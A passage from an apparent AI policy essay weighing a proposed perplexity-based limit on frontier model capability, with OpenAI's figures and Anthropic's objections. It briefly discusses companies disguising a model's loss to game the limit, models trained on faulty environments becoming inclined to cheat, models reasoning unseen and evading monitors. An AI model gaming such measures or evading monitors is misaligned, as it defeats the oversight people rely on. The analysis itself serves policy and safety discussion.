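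Heavy monitoring could also concentrate power. An agency that could stop any training run could block those of a president's critics or protect companies with close ties to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping strong AI in a few hands makes society less resilient, since fewer people can use it for defence and one failure affects everyone. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say. Limits that the biggest companies agreed among themselves could make that future more likely, because those companies would also be deciding how far their competitors could go.

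These objections apply much more strongly to a power to stop AI development than to a power to inspect it. Requirements to keep logs, report near misses and let in investigators don't depend on choosing the right threshold, and the records would help people choose better ones. At present only the companies know what their unreleased models do, and outside access would let others learn this too. Most of these duties could also be limited to the few companies that train the most capable models, so they wouldn't affect universities or start-ups.

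But if the warning period is short, somebody must also be able to act on what the inspectors find, and the people who wrote the rule would want to limit that power in advance. A law could let an agency pause only named kinds of training, for a fixed number of weeks, subject to a quick appeal to a court. That is slower than giving one official full discretion, and the table at the start of this section gives an idea of what is lost with each month of delay.

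### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for building smarter AI as well as for limiting it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

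For a measure they turned to perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

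and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. It is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity *loss*.

Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text during the first stage of training, called pretraining, and that later techniques mainly harness it. To predict the next line of a program well, for instance, a model has to work out what the program does. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures he released, measured on text that the models had not seen:

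| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 |

A company can measure perplexity early, before the later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would also cover better methods that get more out of the same chips, which a limit on computing power would miss. Models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, so the limit would restrain one of the changes that make AI harder to monitor. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

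Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on pretraining loss.

His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples, which compare models on a combined score of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own figures strengthen the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an essay on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that perplexity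 hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have missed most of the progress of those years.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model to make its loss look worse without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the playful example that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would look poor. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their results, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

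The third objection is the most serious for safety. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A poorly designed limit could produce models that are weaker at prediction and more inclined to cheat.

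Both companies have an interest in the answer, since a limit on any one measure hurts whichever company relies on it most. An outside estimate suggests that a perplexity limit would slow AI, but not enough to be the only limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35–75%). If that fraction held for an ability that now doubles every four months, the doubling time would lengthen to nearly eight. Over the nine months between a missed trigger and an effective response, the ability would grow about 2.2 times instead of 4.8 times. Ivanov warns that the leading companies' models may behave differently, particularly if a limit gave their developers a reason to concentrate on improvements other than perplexity.

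Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and could be one part of a larger system. Kaplan makes a compatible suggestion, which is to track loss together with a model's overall ability after training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company could still cheat on one of these measures, but would find it harder to hide a dangerous model from all of them.

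Any such agreement would need to come quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of this change comes from how OpenAI made its measurements. If the change is real, the fall from 0.76, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's next range, would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.
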